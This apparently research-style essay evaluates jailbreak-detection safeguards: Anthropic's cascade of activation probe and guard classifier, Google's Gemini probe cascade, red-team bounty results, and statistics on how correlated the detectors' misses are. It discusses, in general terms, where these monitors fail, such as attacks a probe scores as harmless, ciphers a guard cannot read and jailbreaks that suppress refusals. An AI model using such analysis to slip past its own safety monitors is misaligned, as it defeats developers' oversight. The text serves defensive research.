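How much this reduces detection depends on why the probe misses attacks. Suppose its scores for attacks and for harmless traffic are normally distributed, with means 5.3 standard deviations apart. It misses 1.4% of attacks if its threshold flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, but only about 0.01% if the threshold sends 5.5% of harmless traffic to the guard. Nearly all the attacks missed at the stricter threshold score above the looser one, so they reach the guard. Now suppose the probe scores one kind of attack the same as harmless traffic. Then 94.5% of those attacks never reach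 the guard. The cascade saves money at little risk in the first case, but in the second it loses most of the benefit of a guard that can catch attacks the probe misses.

The more attacks the guard catches that the probe scores as harmless, the more the full average gains over the probe alone, and the more attacks the cascade misses because it runs the guard only on exchanges the probe flags. One way to measure this loss is to run the guard on a random sample of the exchanges that the probe passed, and on attacks in particular. Cunningham and colleagues do not report such a check for the production system.

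### Google's cascade replaces the probe's verdict

In the two-threshold cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, the language model's yes or no replaces the probe's score when that score falls between the thresholds; the two are never averaged. If the probe's score is just below the upper threshold and the language model answers no, Google's cascade lets the prompt through. Anthropic's formula could still block it, because a high probe logit can outweigh a mildly negative guard logit. Above the upper threshold, Google's cascade uses only the probe's score, while Anthropic's system runs the guard on every exchange over its single threshold, so the guard can always lower the combined score.

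The difference arises partly because Google's prompted model gives no score to average, while Anthropic's fine-tuned guard gives a logit.

The Gemini results are still relevant to averaging because they show that a probe can correct a stronger model. As the band between the thresholds widens, more prompts go to the language model, until it classifies all of them. Kramár and colleagues found that the error first fell and then rose as the band widened, which would not happen if the language model were always at least as good as the probe. Beyond some point, the language model was replacing confident probe classifications that had been right more often than its own. At about a fiftieth of the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, their cascade already had a lower error.

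Long prompts may be one source of this benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest model tested, missed 55% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 3% for the selected probe. A cascade that relies on the probe's high scores can catch many of the attacks that Flash Lite misses.

This evidence also has weaknesses. The error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues used the test data to locate the best points on the cost curve, though they consider this unproblematic because the sweep varies only one parameter. They also monitored only prompts, and only for cyberattacks.

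Neither company took one pair of detectors and compared averaging their scores with using the second detector's score alone. Anthropic's earlier cascade used only the small guard's score after the first check, but a different detector did that check, so the new cascade's improvement over it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. A simple experiment could keep the probe, the guard and the first threshold fixed, and compare z_final with z_guard alone on the exchanges that reach the guard.

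### One vulnerability against five

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack four systems in turn. Each attacker had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused | Relative compute |
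|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply guards | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One guard for whole exchanges | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two guards | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and guard averaged | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system has the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, but only one vulnerability was found in it, which is too few to support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it is the most robust. At the two-guard cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be due to chance.

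The probe system received 26% of the 767,000 attempts on the two cascades. If both were equally strong, each of the six vulnerabilities would have had a 26% chance of turning up in the probe system, and the chance of at most one turning up there would be 51%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the probe system's rate of vulnerabilities per attempt to the earlier cascade's runs from about 0.01 to 5, so the probe system could be far more robust than the earlier cascade or several times less robust.

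Even compared with the original pair of guards, which had 13 vulnerabilities, a system that is no better would have a 15% chance of a result this good by the same calculation. If the true rates were those in the table, each cascade would need about 8 million attempts for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but a red-teamer typically sends many versions of the same attack, so the real uncertainty is greater.

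The denominators aren't quite comparable either. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, in order to leave out people who used their access for other purposes. Whose attempts were counted therefore depends partly on how often the system refuses.

They also point to the time it took to find a vulnerability. The only one found in the probe system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery for any other system. But the quickest of five discoveries will usually be faster than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average for the two-guard cascade was 33 hours, slightly longer than for the probe system.

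No one in the paid programme got the probe system to give all eight answers in enough detail. The same was true of the two-guard cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. It is encouraging that one group of people made 198,000 attempts on the probe system without finding a universal jailbreak, but this is limited evidence of how the system would hold up against other attackers.

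Better counts would still not isolate the effect of averaging, because the two cascades differed in other ways. The second cascade based its final decision on an average instead of one guard, but it also replaced the extra-small guard with a probe, sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of about 10%, and protected Sonnet 4.5 instead of Opus 4. The change of protected model matters because the probe depends on that model's activations and the two models may differ in how often they refuse on their own. Comparisons with the older systems have further problems because, before testing the cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria.

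### False alarms and cost in production

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the system scored live Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic compares this rate with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers and calls the difference an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But Cunningham and colleagues define the rate as the share of all queries that the system refuses, so it also counts any refusals of real attacks.

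The probe system flagged about 500 exchanges per million, compared with 360 for the cascade of two guards in the same table. The figures come from different models and periods, so they don't prove that the probe caused the extra flags, although its false alarms on scientific requests are one possible explanation. The difference also makes the robustness claim harder to assess, because some of any improvement in the vulnerability rate may come from flagging more traffic.

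The saving in compute is much better established. The probe system uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-guard cascade and about a fortieth as much as the single guard. Most of the saving comes from running a guard on 5.5% of traffic instead of all of it. Anthropic estimates the overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4. This saving is a good reason to prefer the probe system even if it is only as robust as the two-guard cascade.

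The probe seems to have been a late addition to the project. In a version of the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues present the two-guard cascade as the production system and report its 0.036% refusal rate and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries. They mention the probe only as something they explore at the end.

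### Later statements from Anthropic

Anthropic has since published more about its safeguards, but little of it bears directly on averaging probe and classifier scores. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, when it launched its upgraded classifiers and bug bounty. Bounty participants and outside testers had found some privately, and fixing them had taken longer than the company hoped. This record covers several generations of classifiers, most of which had no probe in their published designs.

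Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a much stricter policy for a more capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. In August it cut these diversions by about 85% by making the classifier's constitution more detailed and retraining on new data. The announcement doesn't attribute any of this reduction to a probe or to a change in how scores are combined. It also shows that false alarms depend heavily on where a company draws the line between allowed and forbidden content, so the 0.05% rate for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't predict the rate for later models.

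In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the human participants in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these classifiers use a probe, so we can't infer how the ensemble would do. But the comparison of one vulnerability with five relies on the same kind of human bounty, and automated attackers might find many more in both systems.

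## What rank correlation between the two scores shows

Cunningham and colleagues found that the small guard gained more from being combined with the probe than with the extra-small guard. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the small guard's scores than the extra-small guard's did. They take this as a sign that the probe adds something new, which would explain the larger gain.

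### Ranking six attacks

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two detectors place the same inputs. One ranks the inputs by each score, from 1 for the lowest upwards, and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If no inputs are tied, this simplifies to

r_s = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

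where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. Here are six invented attacks:

| Attack | Probe's logit | Guard's logit | Probe's rank | Guard's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2.8 | 6.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | −2.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| E | −0.7 | −1.0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| F | −2.0 | −4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

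The squared differences add up to 8, so r_s = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated on average, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The rank correlation r_s depends only on the order of the scores. If the guard's logit for attack B were 20 instead of 6.5, the Pearson correlation of the raw logits would fall from 0.74 to 0.57, but r_s would stay at 0.77. One can therefore compare a probe and a guard without putting their scores on the same scale. When inputs tie, each gets the average of their ranks, and the shortcut formula no longer applies. Ties also lower the result slightly. For example, if rounding gave half of all inputs a guard's highest score, the rank correlation between its rounded and unrounded scores would be 0.94.

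For normally distributed scores, the rank correlation and the Pearson correlation differ by at most 0.02. A rank correlation computed within one class is therefore a good substitute for ρ in the conditions for a gain from averaging.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning of Cunningham and colleagues has four steps:

1. On jailbreak attempts, the probe and the small guard have a lower rank correlation than the two guards have with each other.
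2. Detectors whose scores are less correlated make more independent errors.
3. The probe makes more independent errors because it uses signals that the guards don't.
4. Those signals explain why the average of the probe and the small guard works so well.

The difference in correlation is probably not due to chance in sampling. With about 7,000 exchanges, a rank correlation has a standard error of at most about 0.012 if the exchanges are independent. They aren't independent, and if they give only as much information as 200 independent ones, the standard error could be as high as 0.07. The size of the difference therefore matters, but the written argument relies only on which correlation is lower.

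The other steps are much weaker. The chart's caption says that probes and guards "make more independent errors than pairs of external classifiers". But the chart shows correlations between scores, and an error depends on which side of a threshold a score falls, so the chart doesn't directly measure whether the errors are independent.

Two detectors' scores can have a rank correlation near zero even when the detectors miss exactly the same attacks. This is because rank correlation gives equal weight to disagreements anywhere in the order, while a good detector's misses are all at the bottom. Suppose each of two detectors misses the 100 attacks it scores lowest out of 7,000. If these are the same 100 for both, and their rankings of the other 6,900 are unrelated, the rank correlation is only 0.04.

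Suppose two detectors rank attacks identically except at the bottom, where each detector's lowest 100 attacks are the other's next-lowest 100. The rank correlation is above 0.9999, but if each detector misses only its lowest 100, no attack gets past both. Real detectors won't be this extreme, and if their scores are jointly normal, a lower correlation does mean fewer shared misses. But a rank correlation over all attacks can't show whether that relation holds for the few attacks that the detectors miss.

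### Agreement about the label

Two good detectors will have correlated scores simply because both give harmful inputs higher scores than harmless ones. Suppose each score has a separation of 2, the two are uncorrelated within each class, and half the inputs are harmful. Within a class, each score has a variance of 1 and the covariance is 0. When one pools the classes, the class means are 1 above and 1 below the overall mean, which adds 1 to each variance and 1 to the covariance. The pooled Pearson correlation is then

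(0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

even though the detectors have nothing in common except that both work. If a share h of the inputs is harmful, the general formula is

r_pooled = (ρ + h(1−h)δ₁δ₂) / √((1 + h(1−h)δ₁²)(1 + h(1−h)δ₂²))

Rank correlation has the same problem, because it can be nonzero even when the two scores are independent within each class. If the classes are also equal in size, the correlation equals 3 · (AUROC₁ − 0.5) · (AUROC₂ − 0.5), whatever the distributions of the scores.

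| Separation of each detector | AUROC of each | Pooled Pearson correlation | Pooled rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The within-class correlation is zero in every row, so the whole pattern comes from the scores' accuracy. Pooling harmful and harmless inputs can also make the less redundant of two pairs of scores look more redundant. A pair with separations of 3 and no within-class correlation has a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.69, while a pair with separations of 1 and a within-class correlation of 0.5 has a pooled correlation of 0.60. Computing the correlation separately for each class avoids this problem.

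It isn't clear how far this affects Anthropic's chart. Some of the stored attempts presumably ended in refusals or useless answers, and Cunningham and colleagues do not specify whether the correlations cover every attempt or only those with a harmful reply. If they cover every attempt, accuracy is unlikely to explain the finding. The probe was more accurate than the extra-small guard, so pooling should have raised the probe's correlation with the small guard slightly more. With the invented separations used earlier (5.3 for the small guard, 5.2 for the probe and 4.7 for the weaker guard), equal class sizes and a within-class correlation of 0.5 for both pairs, the pooled correlation with the small guard would be 0.937 for the probe and 0.930 for the weaker guard.

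Refused attempts could also have lowered the probe's correlation. Suppose half the attempts ended in a refusal, and the two guards score these as high as the successful ones because the prompt is harmful, while the probe scores them 2 standard deviations lower because the model is refusing. If every pair of detectors has a correlation of 0.9 within each group, the probe's overall correlation with the small guard would be 0.64, against 0.9 for the two guards. The probe would look far more independent only because of exchanges in which no attack succeeded. Repeating the calculation on harmful replies alone would show whether refusals caused the lower correlation.

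The chart also leaves out harmless traffic, where correlation matters more as the threshold gets stricter. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the correlation for WildChat, which they used to set their thresholds.

### A noisy copy

Two scores can have a low correlation within a class even when combining them gains nothing, because adding noise to a score lowers its correlation with other scores. Suppose a guard's score has a within-class variance of 1, and a second score is made by adding independent noise with the same variance. The second score has the same distance between its class means, but its standard deviation is √2, so its separation is δ₁/√2, or 0.71 times the original's. Its within-class correlation with the original is also 1/√2, or 0.71.

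A weaker score helps only if the correlation ρ is below the relative separation δ₂/δ₁. Here the two are equal, so the best weight for the copy is zero, as expected for a score that is just the original plus noise. Adding more noise lowers ρ and δ₂/δ₁ by the same factor, so they remain equal.

The table compares three possible partners for a guard with a separation of 2, which has an AUROC of 0.921 alone.

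| Partner | Correlation with the guard | Partner's separation | AUROC with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with nine times as much noise variance | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.921 |
| Copy with equal noise variance | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.921 |
| Different detector, equally accurate | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.932 |

Choosing the partner with the lowest correlation would mean choosing the noisier copy, but the only useful partner is the one with the highest correlation. Averaging the guard with either copy at equal weights would lower the AUROC. Standardising both scores and averaging the guard with the less noisy copy lowers it to 0.904.

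Anthropic's probe is not just a noisy copy of the small guard. It was almost as accurate as the guard, and a noisy copy that kept 98% of the guard's separation would have a correlation of 0.98 with it. If the within-class correlation is well below that, the probe must add information. This conclusion depends largely on the probe's accuracy, and a low correlation alone would not be enough to support it.

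The difference between two equally accurate scores may be only noise. Suppose the probe and the guard both measure the same thing, such as how explicit a request is, and each adds its own errors from its training. If each has a separation of 2 and their correlation is 0.5, averaging cancels some of the noise and raises the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.949. The scores are complementary because each improves the other, but neither detector uses a kind of evidence that the other lacks. Two guards trained from different random seeds might improve each other in the same way.

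### Activations or something else

Even if the two detectors do respond to different things, the reason may not be that the probe reads activations. The probe and the small guard also differ in base model (Claude Sonnet 4 for the probe, the smaller Haiku 4.5 for the guard), training labels, amount of training data and loss function. The choice of labels hardly affected the probe's accuracy, but two equally accurate probes can still rank attacks differently.

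The two guards came from the same training pipeline, so their scores may correlate more strongly than is usual for two guards. Scores from another company's guard might correlate with the small guard's scores as weakly as the probe's do.

A few more correlations, all computed within one class, would help to separate these explanations:

| Pair of detectors | What the correlation would test |
|---|---|
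| Small guard and a guard fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 | whether a different base model is enough to lower agreement |
| Small guard and a probe on Haiku 4.5 | whether reading activations lowers agreement when the base model is the same |
| Small guard and a Sonnet 4 probe trained on yes-or-no labels | whether the labels matter |
| Two small guards with different random seeds | how much training noise lowers agreement between guards |
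| Two Sonnet 4 probes with different seeds and training examples | how much training noise lowers agreement between probes |

If scores from the guard fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 correlated as weakly with the small guard's scores as the probe's scores do, the simplest explanation would be the difference in base models. The two probes should be trained on different examples as well as with different seeds, because a new seed alone may hardly change a linear probe.

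The last two pairs also allow a rough correction for noise. One divides the correlation between the probe and the guard by the square root of the product of the two same-type correlations. If the probe and guard correlate at 0.60, two probes at 0.80 and two guards at 0.90, the corrected value is

0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.71

so training noise would account for some of the disagreement but not most of it.

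The choice of attacks also affects the correlations. If the red-teamers were attacking systems protected by text guards, they would have kept and refined the wordings that fooled those guards. Such attacks would tend to lower both guards' scores together while affecting the probe less, making the guards look more alike and the probe more independent than other attacks would.

Scores also correlate because some harmful requests are more blatant than others. Mishra and colleagues tested whether Latent Guard's score follows the protected model's refusals. Among harmful prompts, the score at the last token of the request separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.71. A classifier based only on word counts reached 0.62, so some of this separation is possible without access to the model's decision. The features that make a request look harmful also make models more likely to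 refuse it.

They therefore compared only prompts that the same share of other models had refused, and Latent Guard's AUROC fell to 0.59. At the last token before the reply it fell from 0.90 to 0.76, so the score there did follow the individual model's decision. A similar control, computing the correlation within groups of equally explicit attacks, would help to explain why a probe and a guard agree. The ordinary within-class correlation is still the right one for predicting the gain from averaging, because two detectors that both miss the subtle attacks make overlapping errors, whatever the reason.

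### Measuring the added information

A simpler, more direct test is whether the probe improves predictions of the label once the guard's score is known. One can fit the logistic regression used for stacking twice on labelled validation data, first with the guard's score alone and then with both scores, and compare the two fits on held-out data. The comparison can use log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the regression gave to the true label. It can also use the number of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate, with a paired test of the difference.

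This regression avoids the problems with correlation. If the probe's score is only a noisy copy of the guard model's, it gets a coefficient near zero and doesn't improve held-out predictions. Agreeing with the guard model about the label doesn't count against the probe, since the regression measures only what the probe adds.

If the guard's logit isn't linear in the true log-odds, adding a second score that is just a curved version of the first will lower the log loss, even though it adds no information and doesn't change the order of any inputs. Fitting a flexible curve to the guard's score in both regressions prevents this, and so does judging the result by attacks caught. A plain regression can also fail to show that a probe is useful if the two detectors miss different attacks, in which case the higher of the two scores belongs in the regression as well.

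Miao and colleagues, who combine three scores for answer correctness, measured a gain when they added likelihood confidence to the internal scores. They infer that likelihood confidence must carry information the internal scores lack. By the same reasoning, the lower attack success rate of Anthropic's ensemble is better evidence than rank correlation that the probe and the small guard are complementary.

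The gain still doesn't reveal what the added information is. A probe might improve on a guard only because it responds to some telltale words that the guard ignores. To check this, one trains a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word appears, on the probe's training examples and adds its score to both regressions. Suppose that the guard has a separation of 2, that the word-count score has a separation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the guard's, and that the probe is a noisy copy of the word-count score:

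| Scores in the regression | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Guard | 0.921 |
| Guard and probe | 0.933 |
| Guard and word counts | 0.943 |
| Guard, word counts and probe | 0.943 |

The probe's scores are uncorrelated with the guard's, and combining the two improves on the guard alone, so the probe passes both tests of complementarity. But the word counts do better, and the probe adds nothing once they are in the regression.

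Real probes often do better than word counts, but the margin varies widely. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes from four model families on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound unsafe. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a similar dataset, the same classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the lead was only 0.03 in one family.

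Word counts may also be too weak a control. Mishra and colleagues trained several classifiers on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. One used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text. They tested all of them on their reworded requests, with the same thresholds as before:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
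|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

The probe clearly outperformed word counts but did about as well as sentence embeddings. Much of the information it got from the activations was therefore also available from a small text model. To show that activations add information that sentence embeddings don't, a developer should also include an embedding classifier in the regression.

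One exception was harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, with a clear lead in all 15 models. The other was ordinary instructions with one or two alarming words added. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on these harmless prompts alone, the probes caught about 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did, while an embedding classifier and Llama Guard 3 each caught only 3 points more.

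This second result is the most promising sign that a probe could correct a guard's false alarms. But at that threshold, the linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, so it partly replaced one kind of false alarm with another. These comparisons also test each detector separately. A regression on the combined scores would show whether adding the probe improves on the guard alone.

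The test data must leave information for the activation probe to add beyond the surface of the text, such as its words, length and sentiment. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* expresses this requirement as I(a; Y | S) > 0, where a is the activations, Y is the label and S is the surface of the text. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much information a adds about Y once S is known. If the words nearly determine the label, it must be close to zero for any detector. The researchers judged that four of seven public compliance benchmarks had this problem. On one of them, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.982 and the activation probe only 0.784.

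They also built a benchmark on which word counts can't predict the label. Each of its 200 templates combines two rules with two scenarios, and the correct verdict for each scenario depends on the rule, so neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label alone. Word counts had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Their earlier activation probes and the guards scored 0.50 to 0.54, including a guard that receives the rule as its policy. A general model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of the cases. Probes and guards that detect violations well on ordinary data can therefore both be unable to apply a rule to a scenario, and averaging their scores is unlikely to fix this.

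Even with good controls, a positive coefficient has several possible explanations. Mishra and colleagues point out that in a regression that predicts harm from a probe's score and controls for the model's refusal, the score's coefficient should be positive whether the score reflects the wording, the model's plan to refuse or a deeper judgment of harm. The same applies to a probe added to a guard. A developer who only wants to catch more attacks can accept any of these explanations, but a score that tracks the plan to refuse will fail on jailbreaks that stop the model from refusing.

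### Where rank correlation is still useful

Rank correlation is an easy way to screen possible partners for a guard. If two candidates are equally accurate, the one whose scores correlate less with the guard's within each class should help more, at least in the normal model. If a candidate is no more accurate than the guard and their scores have a correlation of 0.95 within each class, averaging them increases the separation by at most 1.3%, which rarely justifies running a second large model.

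A developer can also estimate the rank correlation on harmless inputs from unlabelled ordinary traffic. When only one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the difference between harmful and harmless exchanges adds almost nothing to the pooled correlation. For two detectors with separations of 2 and no correlation on harmless inputs, it adds only 0.004. The developer can then use the highest-scoring exchanges to check whether both detectors raise false alarms on the same inputs.

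The rank differences for individual exchanges can be more informative than the correlation coefficient. Reading the exchanges that one detector ranks near the top and the other near the bottom may reveal a cipher that the guard model can't decode, or a harmless chemistry question to which only the probe gives a high score.

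## Correlation between the two detectors' errors

The most direct way to check whether a probe and a guard err independently is to count the attacks that both miss. Anthropic's chart of rank correlations doesn't include this count.

### Counting shared misses

A developer fixes both thresholds, runs both detectors on the same harmful inputs, and records whether each detector caught or missed each input. Here is an invented result for 1,000 harmful inputs:

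| | Guard misses | Guard catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Probe catches | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The guard misses 20% of all attacks but 50 of the 100 attacks that the probe misses. If its misses were independent of the probe's, it would miss 20 of those 100.

The error correlation φ expresses this excess on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the ordinary correlation between two variables that equal 1 when a detector misses and 0 when it doesn't. Let a be the number of attacks that both miss, b the number that only the probe misses, c the number that only the guard misses, and d the number that both catch. Then

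φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

which is 30,000/120,000, or 0.25, in the example. That may look low, but φ can't reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* With 100 and 200 misses, the largest possible value is 0.67, when the guard also misses everything the probe misses. The smallest is −0.17, when they share no misses.

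If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that get past both detectors is exactly

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

In this example, the probability that both detectors err is 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.05. It would be 0.02 if their errors were independent, and the correlation adds the other 0.03.

A second detector can still be useful when φ is positive. In the example, adding the guard to the probe cuts missed attacks from 100 to 50, though it also adds false alarms.

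Comparing values of φ at different thresholds is risky. Suppose the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 among harmful inputs. If each detector misses half the attacks, φ is 0.33, and they share a third more misses than independent detectors would. If each misses only 1%, φ falls to 0.12, but they share 13 times as many misses as independent detectors would. Two good detectors can therefore have a low φ and still share many more misses than expected by chance, so developers should also report the four counts used to calculate φ.

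### How few attacks decide the result

φ has the same formula as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a classifier's predictions with the true labels. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, derive confidence intervals for it from the random variation in the four counts. For the example, their basic method gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.33. The usual interval for a correlation assumes normally distributed data and would be too narrow here (0.19 to 0.31). The 50 shared misses are only 5% of the attacks but account for about 63% of the variance of the estimate.

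Good detectors have even fewer shared misses to count. Suppose Anthropic's probe and small guard each missed 100 of the 7,000 stored jailbreaks. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 1.4. If they shared 4, the 95% interval for the expected number would run from about 1.1 to 10.2. That would be consistent with independence, but also with seven times as many shared misses as expected under independence.

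### False alarms

The same table for harmless inputs shows how often the two detectors raise false alarms together. A developer should keep it separate from the table of misses, because pooling the two can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose each detector misses 20% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent within each class. Pooling equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs would then give a φ of 0.10, only because both detectors make most of their errors on attacks.

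If a system blocks an exchange when either detector flags it, the two detectors should ideally miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless inputs, which keeps the combined false positive rate below the sum of their separate rates.

Overlap in false alarms is hard to measure at strict thresholds. With 10,000 harmless inputs and a false positive rate of 0.1%, each detector raises ten false alarms, and if their errors were independent, they would share 0.01 on average. A single shared false alarm gives a φ of 0.10.

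### Other measures from the same table

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of how much classifiers' errors differ. Besides φ, three of them need only the four counts (n is the total number of inputs):

- The disagreement rate, (b + c)/n, is the share of inputs on which exactly one detector is wrong. It is 20% in the example.
- The double-fault rate, a/n, is the share on which both are wrong, here 5%.
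- Yule's Q is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), here 0.67. It has the same sign as φ and is never closer to zero. Unlike φ, it reaches 1 whenever one detector's misses all fall within the other's, even if their miss rates differ.

To see whether such measures predict an ensemble's accuracy, Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers that distinguished malignant from benign breast tumours. The classifiers in a team used different subsets of ten measurements. For each team, the researchers calculated how much more accurate the combined classifier was than the best member, then correlated this gain with each measure. These are the rank correlations when the team averaged its members' outputs:

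| Measure | Correlation with the gain | Sign expected if less overlap helps |
|---|---|---|
| φ | −0.15 | negative |
| Yule's Q | −0.13 | negative |
| Disagreement rate | 0.34 | positive |
| Double-fault rate | 0.33 | negative |

Kuncheva and Whitaker judged these correlations too weak to be useful for prediction. The correlation for the double-fault rate has the wrong sign, probably because teams of weak classifiers share more errors but also have more room to improve. Most gains were small, which makes them hard for any measure to predict.

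The measures correlated much more strongly with the gain from majority voting in a simulation where every classifier had about the same accuracy and every pair about the same dependence. The rank correlations were all at least 0.94 in absolute value. Less overlap in errors does help when everything else is equal, but real classifiers also differ in accuracy. Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the double-fault rate and a measure of how difficult the inputs were correlated reasonably well with a team's accuracy, and both depend partly on the accuracy of its members.

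These experiments used teams of three or more detectors. With two detectors and a rule that flags an input when either one does, the ensemble's miss rate is exactly the double-fault rate among harmful inputs. The weak correlations are a reason not to use φ to predict the gain from averaging or to choose between pairs with different accuracies.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives some support to the view that independent errors matter more than accuracy. The study used logistic regression to combine the predictions of 15 language models on 94 items. Models whose errors correlated less with the others' tended to get larger weights (rank correlation 0.48), while individual accuracy was almost unrelated to weight (−0.08). However, with only 15 models, the 95% interval for the 0.48 correlation runs from about zero to 0.8. A large weight also doesn't show how much the model improved the combined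 prediction.

### The complementarity score in DECK

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, uses a related measure for detectors of hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model makes up. The pairwise complementarity score, C_H, is the share of wrong answers that exactly one of two detectors flags. It is the detectors' disagreement rate on the inputs they should flag.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered 500 trivia questions and got 205 wrong. One detector checked whether repeated answers to the same question contradicted each other. The other, called P(True), used the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true. They disagreed on 51 of the 205 wrong answers, so C_H was 0.25. Chauhan gives enough counts to work out both error tables:

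| | Wrong answers (misses) | Correct answers (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 205 | 295 |
| Errors by the contradiction check | 63 | 58 |
| Errors by P(True) | 58 | 64 |
| Shared errors | 35 | 29 |
| Shared errors if independent | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| φ | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The two detectors share about twice as many misses as independent ones would. Their C_H of 0.25 means that each detector catches some errors that the other misses, but independent detectors with the same miss rates would have a C_H of 0.42. The thresholds are much looser than a safety system could use, with false positive rates of 20% and 22%.

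C_H can be high just because a detector is poor. One detector gave the same score to every GPT-4o response to unanswerable questions, so its flags contained no information. Its C_H with a detector based on token probabilities was still 0.29.

Chauhan also tested whether combining detectors improved AUROC. One pair consisted of a language model that judged the answers and a detector based on token probabilities:

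| Answering model and dataset | C_H | AUROC, judge alone | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.888 | 0.926 |
| GPT-4o, PopQA | 0.51 | 0.789 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HaluEval | 0.41 | 0.549 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4o, SelfAware | 0.33 | 0.511 | 0.473 |

In the last two rows the detectors often disagree, but neither is much better than chance, so combining them doesn't help. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this pair's C_H and its gain in AUROC is about 0.33, which could be due to chance given so few points and such noisy AUROCs.

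### Difficult inputs

Two detectors can also share misses just because some attacks are difficult for any detector. Suppose each detector misses 2% of the attacks in an easy half of the test set and 38% in a difficult half, and within each half their misses are independent. Each then misses 20% overall. Independence would predict that both miss 4% of all attacks, but the actual share is

(0.02² + 0.38²) / 2 = 7.2%

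which gives a φ of about 0.20. Nearly all the shared misses are in the difficult half.

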